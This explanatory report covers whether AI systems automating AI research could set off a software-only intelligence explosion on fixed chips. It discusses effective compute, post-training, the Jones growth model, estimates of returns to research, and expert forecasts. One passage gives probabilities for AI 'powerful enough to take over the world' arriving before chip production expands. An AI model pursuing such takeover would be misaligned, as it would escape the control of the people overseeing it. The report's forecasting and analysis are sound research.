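# The shift from compute scaling to software gains, and whether software alone could set off an intelligence explosion

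## What is a software-only intelligence explosion?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes those systems better at AI research, and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of computer chips stays fixed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define software broadly, as nearly everything except the hardware: the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, the data, the instructions people give it, and the programs they build around it.

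Nobody has yet seen such an explosion, and researchers disagree about whether one is possible. The question has become more pressing since late 2024, because more of AI progress now comes from software and less from bigger training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The people looking for software improvements therefore already have AI helping them.

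### How developers build a frontier model

The most capable AI systems at any given time, called frontier models, are mostly large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute, and developers buy specialised chips to do it.

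Pretraining comes first. Developers gather and clean a huge body of data, much of it text from the internet, and train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts and code but, without further training, mostly continues text in the style of its training data.

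Post-training is all the training after that. Some of it is imitation, where the model trains on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part that matters most for the explosion debate. In RL, a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers first used RL on language models with scores based on human preferences, which helped turn base models into chatbots. They have since moved towards tasks that a program can grade, such as maths problems with known answers.

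Each such task needs an RL environment, which consists of the task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader that scores the attempt. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how to build one for coding from a past bug fix in a public code repository and the tests programmers wrote for that fix. The model gets a copy of the code from before the fix and tries to correct the bug. The attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks. The model makes many attempts, which no person has to read, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

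A developer then places the trained model inside a scaffold (or harness), a program that gives it tools, memory, instructions and ways to split up work, without changing its weights. The scaffold also manages the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. When a long programming job exceeds this limit, the model has usually summarised its work and continued from the summary, which can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, describes a different arrangement in Codex, the company's coding program: the model keeps running notes and can search its earlier context windows for anything the notes missed.

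Developers use compute for much more than the final training run. They also use it to run finished models (inference compute) and to test ideas in trial runs before committing to a large run (experimental compute). Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, use a lot of inference compute. In a software-only explosion, all of these uses would have to share a fixed stock of chips.

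### Software progress and effective compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This progress can come from better algorithms, data or training methods. To compare capability across models, researchers need a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests).

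Effective compute combines software and hardware in one quantity:

effective compute = efficiency gain from software × training compute

Suppose a lab needs 100 units of compute to train a model to a certain score. It then finds a method that reaches the same score with 50 units, an efficiency gain of 2. If the lab also doubles its chips and trains with 200 units, the new run is equivalent to one that uses 2 × 200 = 400 units with the old method. Effective compute has risen fourfold, with one doubling from software and one from hardware. To get the same fourfold gain without new chips, the lab would have to halve its compute requirement twice.

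The efficiency gain is hard to measure. It may be scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the amount of training compute, and a single multiplier then describes it badly. Other improvements are hard to convert into compute at all. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation and adding an easy interface. ChatGPT was plainly more useful than the raw model, but it is unclear how many times more pretraining would have made the raw model equally useful.

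In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This can greatly reduce the compute needed for the small model, but Epoch AI notes that it does not give access to capabilities beyond those of the larger model. Distillation can therefore count as a large efficiency gain without advancing the frontier. It could still contribute to an intelligence explosion by letting a lab run more AI researchers with the same compute, though it would not make any of them smarter.

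### The shift since late 2024

For several years, developers improved models mainly by making pretraining runs larger. OpenAI increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), and most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model.

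Post-training had been such a small expense that developers could multiply it cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and that a developer could match an existing model with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. These figures are rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

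GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. Kourabi and Patel of the industry research firm SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the then-current GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. By their account, post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's flagship models.

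Other developers did not shift as far away from pretraining. Kourabi and Patel credit Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining over the same period, and they think Google used less than 5 per cent as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. OpenAI's releases are therefore good evidence of how much post-training can improve an older base model, but weaker evidence that the whole industry had stopped depending on pretraining.

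Even so, spending on RL grew quickly. Kourabi and Patel found that by January 2026 more than 35 companies had been founded to sell RL environments. Some of these companies clone well-known websites so that a model can practise ordering food or filling in forms. Each cloned site costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending, including RL environments, in the billions of dollars.

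Meanwhile, compute kept growing. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That spending covers experiments as well as final training runs, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

Pretraining also came back. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). The main technical change is in the title of The Next Web's report, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model "a new base, a new pre-train" in a remark read out on the podcast CoRecursive. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model came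 from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. OpenAI attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

Developers still buy more chips every year, but after 2024 they began to get a larger part of their gains from what they do with a model after pretraining. This shift makes the recent record hard to use as evidence about a software-only explosion. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, but budgets for experiments were rising quickly at the time, so developers were not working with fixed hardware. Nobody knows how many of the same improvements researchers would have found without the extra chips.

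### What counts as an explosion

Chan and colleagues describe the feedback loop as follows. AI systems that can do research enlarge a lab's effective workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. A lab can use a software improvement almost at once, but a better chip must first be manufactured, so a software loop could run much faster than a hardware one.

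This feedback loop can operate without accelerating progress, however. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a lab and take six months to halve the compute each of them needs to run. The same chips can then run twice as many. Progress is accelerating if the doubled workforce achieves the next halving in four months and the one after that in less than three. But if the easy ideas have gone and the next halving takes eight months, progress is slowing despite the larger workforce. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

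Full automation of AI research is therefore different from an explosion, and Eth and Davidson give it a separate name, ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Chan and colleagues calculate that one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems do. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Progress would speed up sharply, but with r below 1 the speed-up would then fade. Acceleration may not have to wait until every task is automated. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently rapid automation of both hardware and software research can set off an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

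In an intelligence explosion, the rate of progress itself rises. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold every year for a decade, the total change would be enormous, but this would not be an explosion because the rate of improvement would stay the same. The rate must also rise without outside help, so a speed-up does not count if it happens because companies hire more people or install more chips. Economists who study the question use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth in AI capabilities that speeds up with no growth in such outside inputs. Chan and colleagues treat this as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but reserve the word "explosion" for the compression of years of advances into months or less. A mild acceleration could therefore sustain itself for some time before meeting their definition.

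AI could also speed up its own development through hardware, by designing better chips or running the robots that make them. An explosion driven by hardware would depend on manufacturing and construction, which usually take years. The difference matters to governments because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or setting thresholds for training compute, and Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make these measures outdated. They hold hardware constant to simplify the analysis but do not expect it to stay constant. New chips would keep arriving, which makes an intelligence explosion of some kind more likely than the software-only analysis implies.

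The general idea is much older than the software-only version. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 about machines that would outstrip human thought, and the British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 essay. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a better one still. He argued that this was possible but did not model how much research each improvement would take. Davidson did so in a 2023 report on "takeoff", the passage from AI that can do a modest part of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. In his model, effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can perform. AI takes over a growing share of research into both chips and software, and both kinds of research raise effective compute further. Two years later, Eth and Davidson asked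 whether progress would still accelerate without the feedback from chip research.

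## Why might the shift to software make an explosion more likely, or less?

The shift has moved developers' effort towards work that AI systems are good at, such as writing code, which could strengthen the feedback loop between AI research and AI capabilities. But if the recent gains depended on growing compute budgets, the loop would weaken once a lab was limited to the chips it already owns.

People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it mostly agree that AI will speed up AI research, but they disagree about whether research would keep accelerating without new chips. Experts at a July 2025 workshop differed on how likely rapid acceleration is, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

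### Why more likely

The optimistic argument (optimistic about speed, that is) has four premises. The question after each premise is the one that tests it.

1. Software improvements can make AI much more capable on the chips a lab already has. *What is measured software progress made of?*
2. AI systems can take over the search for these improvements, because work on post-training, data and scaffolds is digital, quick to test and often automatically graded. *How much are AI systems speeding up AI research now, and can they make their own training environments and data?*
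3. A lab can put an improved model back to work on research at once, and later improvements build on earlier ones. *Do better scaffolds compound or give a one-time boost?*
4. Each improvement adds enough research capacity to bring the next one sooner. *When would automated research keep accelerating?*

If all four hold, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. It would still be unclear how fast and how far the acceleration would go, and whether AI that is better at AI research would also be better at everything else.

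Eth and Davidson offer the first premise as an answer to people who doubt that AI systems could build better chips fast enough to drive an explosion.

The case for automating AI research depends on what the work involves, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks it is mostly engineering. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes researchers taking a system that works, scaling up part of it, fixing what breaks and scaling up again. Much of the rest is rerunning experiments with different settings. Now and then someone has a much bigger idea, such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In May 2026 Clark thought that AI systems could not yet produce such ideas, but that they could improve themselves without them, though more slowly.

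Some of this work is also easy to check, which suits it to RL. One of Clark's examples is the kernel, the code that maps an operation such as matrix multiplication onto a chip. A faster kernel gets more work out of the same hardware, and a program can check both its speed and its answers. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar prediction for programming in general in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He expects much stronger short-term performance on large, fairly difficult tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

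The shift also shortens the wait between finding an improvement and using it. A lab can use a better scaffold immediately, and it can post-train an existing base model without waiting for a new pretraining run. In one version of the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume the lab retrains from scratch, so it has to use part of its software gains to shorten the training runs. Progress from post-training and scaffolds would reduce the share of gains needed for this.

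### Why less likely

The sceptical argument also has four premises:

1. Some of the recent gains were compute spending under another name. *Are gains from reinforcement learning really gains from compute?*
2. Finding further gains takes experiments that do not get cheaper. *How far do experiments limit research?*
3. Training tasks and data draw on a finite stock of human expertise. *Can AI systems make their own training environments and data?*
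4. Post-training and scaffolds improved quickly because they started from a low base, and that easy growth is now over. *Do better scaffolds compound or give a one-time boost?*

Gains from compute can be mistaken for software progress in several ways. RL uses a lot of compute directly, and scale-dependent improvements need larger training runs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI adds that developers often use a large model to generate data for a smaller one, but researchers usually count only the compute that trained the smaller model, so the large model's compute shows up as an efficiency gain. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in spring 2025 that progress was "too correlated with increased compute" to become a self-fulfilling loop.

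Experiments limit research because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying this of many software innovations. An idea that fails in a small model may also work in a large one. Training a model to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a lab has ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips, each researcher has a tenth as much compute for experiments. More efficient software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but this helps less if the useful experiments are always close in size to the largest training runs.

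Lambert's doubts about human expertise come from practice. He describes researchers looking through data, building intuitions and taking risks on large runs. When his team built Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved the model's maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily optimising a score. He also thought RL worked best in domains already covered in pretraining, and that extending it to new ones would be slow, as in robotics.

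Ho suggests that better data might get around the limits on compute, because its benefits may depend less on the scale of training than those of better algorithms do. If so, perhaps better RL environments alone could produce an explosion. He does not know whether this is possible, and the benefits of better data might turn out to depend on scale too.

Because post-training spending starts from a low base, the first increases cost relatively little. The developer in the earlier example spent $2 million on post-training, so tripling that budget would cost an extra $4 million. After four triplings the budget would be $162 million, and the next tripling would cost an extra $324 million. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the compute for that tripling from its other work.

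Automated research could run into a similar limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others, particularly those where results are easy to check. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a lab's compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut its compute use almost to nothing, the other process still uses as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. The economists call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI also starts to improve the other process.

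An explosion needs the whole loop to work, so one tight enough bottleneck could prevent it, while a looser one would only slow it down. The bottlenecks also don't all affect the same work. For instance, AI systems could still find better pretraining methods after cheap growth in post-training ends, though this may take more experiments.

### Who expects what

Several people in this debate have put probabilities on their views. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). These forecasts cover different events and start from different assumptions, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

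| Forecaster | Event | Starting assumptions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | More than 3 years of AI progress in less than 1 year | AI does all AI research; chips fixed | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | More than 10 years of AI progress in less than 1 year | AI does all AI research; chips fixed | About 20% |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | A large software-only explosion is feasible | AI supplies the research labour; chips fixed | Roughly 50% |
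| Ho of Epoch AI, 2026 | Five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year | AI research is automated | About 15% |
| Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without humans | None | 60% or more |
| METR's experts, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | None; new chips count | 20% (median) |
| METR's superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | The same | 8% (median) |

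Clark predicts when AI could take over AI research, and Davidson and Houlden predict what would happen next. In April 2026, according to Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent. Someone who accepted 30 per cent for automation and Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent for what follows would put the chance of both at 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6).

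Clark and Greenblatt's seemingly sharp disagreement about the same date may be partly due to wording. A system could perhaps build its own successor by repeating known engineering, without being able to do everything human researchers do. Clark gave only a 30 per cent chance for 2027 because he thought the research needed some creativity that AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. If automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he expects the reason to be a fundamental deficiency in the current approach.

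Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress include gains from both chips and software. They assume that software has recently supplied half of these gains, so it would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress in one year. A big enough speed-up at the moment of automation could achieve this even if progress then slowed a little. Their separate estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial speed-up, at least at first, is also about 60 per cent. The figures come from a simulation with very uncertain inputs, and Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

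Greenblatt gave his 50 per cent estimate in the discussion below a post he wrote with Mallen. It was for the "feasibility of software-only singularity", which he defined as a loop that takes effective compute more than 500 times above its trend, equivalent to roughly five years of algorithmic progress. Davidson, replying to him, used the same term to mean only that r would be above 1 when AI first automated the research. After the exchange, Greenblatt raised his estimate to about 60 per cent. The post's own figures of 75 and 60 per cent are for AI powerful enough to take over the world arriving before AI has massively expanded chip production. That could happen without an explosion, for example through a one-time acceleration in software progress.

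The event in METR's survey could happen without any automation of research. It requires effective compute to grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. Growth in chips counts, although both groups thought a significant acceleration there was unlikely and that post-training was the most likely source of one. The two years must end before 2029, so they have to begin by the start of 2027. If the acceleration began in 2028, growth that year would have to make up for slower growth in 2027.

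METR also asked the panel to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' changed little, to 20.5 per cent. This was a pilot with 18 people, so a few different answers could shift the medians.

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. This is only weak evidence that METR's panel was too cautious, because benchmark scores can rise quickly without a threefold acceleration in effective compute.

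Ho's forecast is the easiest to compare with Davidson and Houlden's, since both start from automated research. Davidson and Houlden equate a year of recent progress with about one order of magnitude of effective compute, so their figures amount to about a 60 per cent chance of gaining three orders of magnitude in a year and a 20 per cent chance of gaining ten. Ho is clearly more sceptical. He gives only a 15 per cent chance of gaining five, even though he does not require chips to stay fixed. He expects strong compute bottlenecks but does not think they rule out an explosion.

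## When would automated research keep accelerating?

Once AI systems do all of a lab's research, progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a lab whose single AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the AI's software, so after two months the lab's chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

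The break-even point is four papers. Research can get harder at every step and still speed up, as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The Jones model

Most studies of a software-only explosion use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Call the efficiency of software A and the amount of research labour L. Then:

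rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) stands for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it only about 1.5 times if λ = 0.6, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, which economists call "fishing out".

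Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which efficiency improves each year:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

As efficiency rises, A^β rises too, so a fixed number of researchers achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains. Jones argued that economic growth had stayed steady because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had kept growing.

In an automated lab, better software supplies the extra researchers. Total research labour is then the available compute, C, multiplied by efficiency, as Ord (2026) sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If an AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, the lab can run twice as many. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

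growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

C is part of the constant because the lab has a fixed stock of chips. The outcome now depends on which exponent is larger. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises along with efficiency, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, each gain slows the next one. If they are equal, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is why the threshold for acceleration is 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold for that is 1 too.)

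### Above and below the threshold

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. The table shows both cases for a lab whose first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
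|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 7.9 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 11.2 months |
| All ten together | 35 months | 84 months |

When r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, about 7.7 times the length of the first. For this lab, efficiency would become infinite after 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. People who use the model expect it to stop fitting before then, for instance as the software approaches physical limits.

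Ord also shows that the infinity depends on the form of the equation. If the rate of improvement were proportional to A × log A, each doubling of efficiency would add a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The doubling times would shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series is not finite, so progress would accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date.

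When r is 0.8, progress slows very gradually. Efficiency has to double ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, before the growth rate falls by half. Observers would therefore find it hard to distinguish a lab just below the threshold from one just above it, and heading for an explosion, during the first few doublings.

The value of r also does not determine how fast progress accelerates, which depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.67, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes only 0.79 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes less than five times as long as the first doubling. Eth and Davidson leave out stepping on toes when they project progress after automation, which amounts to setting λ at 1. For a given r above 1, they therefore project faster acceleration than they would with a lower λ.

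### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has a record of fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from research by humans. The simplest method follows from the growth equation. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, L^λ ÷ A^β must have stayed constant, so efficiency doubled λ/β times, or r times, each time research effort doubled. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort therefore gives an estimate of r.

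*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to the United States economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27. This means that doubling research effort raised productivity by only about a fifth. A more careful method in the same paper, which fits the Jones model to the yearly figures and allows for random variation, gives about 0.25.

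They could not estimate λ and β separately. Productivity and research effort had both risen so steadily that the 67 yearly figures held about as much information on the two exponents as three independent ones would. They could not even rule out, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that λ was zero, meaning extra researchers had made no difference. The estimate of r is reasonably precise only if one assumes that researchers matter. Studies of AI could face the same problem, because the records are much shorter and both effort and efficiency have also grown fast, so a study might get r about right and still be badly wrong about the speed of acceleration.

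Estimates for software are much higher than those for the whole economy. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates from Epoch AI's work:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant to advanced AI, but the estimate for it is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much training data a system needs, not how much compute.

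Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better post-training and faster-running models multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which they think could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that don't show up as efficiency could raise it by another factor of two, bringing their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while compute was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen on a fixed supply of chips. These adjustments are informed guesses rather than measurements, and each is big enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold of 1, so r could be on either side of it.

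Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. The central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

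Chan and colleagues average the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, if r stayed constant and nothing else got in the way. But a λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas stepping on toes would make it less than twice as fast. The data may be too thin to separate the two exponents, as with the American figures. If λ is 1 and r has the same value, the explosion still happens, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

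### Weak points in the estimates

An estimate of r can be no more accurate than its measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. This leaves out much of the work of building a model, and it requires deciding where the field ends, even though ideas move between fields. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, were inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language researchers would leave out the people who did that work.

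Whether r comes out above or below 1 can depend on which researchers are counted. Suppose the efficiency of language models doubles three times while the number of language researchers doubles twice. Then r appears to be 1.5. But the true figure is 3 if the wider group whose ideas contributed doubled only once, and 0.75 if it doubled four times. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. A count that is too narrow then makes r look too low.

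Counting the staff of AI companies avoids some of these problems, but headcounts include people who do no research and leave out academics whose ideas the companies use. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and compute spending from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute spending about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language models about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, so effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just under 1. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

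The measure of output is no more reliable, because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers either track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on one benchmark, or fit a statistical model that combines many kinds of progress into one number. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they assumed that efficiency had improved at a constant rate. This assumption would hide any acceleration, such as one that began with reasoning models. The assumption also matters for the simple method of dividing growth rates, which is exact only when growth is steady.

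The derivation uses the compute needed to run a model, which affects how many AI researchers a lab can run, but the estimates for AI use the compute needed to train one. Better training efficiency makes a lab's AI researchers smarter without adding more of them. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for training efficiency only by assuming that such gains are worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call a potentially questionable assumption.

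The equation could be wrong in either direction. A huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case smarter AI would speed up research more than the equation implies. Ord notes that a model in which AI researchers only grow in number describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, not really in intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since a lab could also choose to make its AI smarter. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds, so they undercount progress and may put r too low.

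Other corrections lower the estimate of r for AI. Some measured software progress may depend on larger training runs, and a fixed supply of experimental compute would limit how much extra researchers could do. The AI estimates are close enough to the threshold of 1 that moderate errors matter, unlike the economy-wide r of about 0.3, which is far below it.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

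Even a perfect estimate of r would be based on data from a time when the number of researchers grew fairly gradually, but automation could multiply that number by a million. With λ = 0.6, the Jones model implies that this would make progress about 4,000 times faster, so a lab would finish a year's research in just over two hours. That is hard to believe, because a single training run can take months.

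Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, traces the problem to the model's assumption that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how large the workforce already is. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, try them out and build on the results. Lowering λ does not fix this, because as long as λ is above zero, a large enough workforce in the model can still achieve any speed of progress.

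AI research has the same kind of delays. Some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. AI systems may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement, but not an unlimited one.

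He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Anthropic's agent teams, in which several AI systems work together on one project, are an example. At any moment, progress depends on the number of researchers or the number these tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual threshold applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole improves, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

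In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, so historical estimates of r could settle the question only if they were below 1. Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work.

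### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of r above 1 applies to a lab where AI does everything and the research workforce grows in exact proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers labs where humans still do some of the work. Progress in efficiency accelerates without outside help when

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

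Each of the three factors is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. It is the same ratio as r, but research effort now combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The economists weight the growth of each input by its share of the research budget, because a lab that spends its money well will spend more on inputs that contribute more. If salaries take a third of the budget, a 3 per cent rise in staff counts as a 1 per cent rise in effort.

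The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a lab gets done when its AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. It is small if AI helps with only a few tasks, and grows as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider it the hardest of the three to measure. One way to estimate it is to multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the same model. But there is almost no data on how much labs spend on running AI for research.

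The response of capability to efficiency is how much more capable a model becomes when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent and training compute stays the same. The evidence is best for this quantity because more efficient software has much the same effect as more training compute, and researchers have studied how capability rises with training compute across many models. This equivalence fails if the gains from software improvements depend on the scale of training.

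Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the analysis. On a scale where the same improvement counts as twice the percentage increase, the response of capability to efficiency doubles and the response of research effort to capability halves, so their product stays the same.

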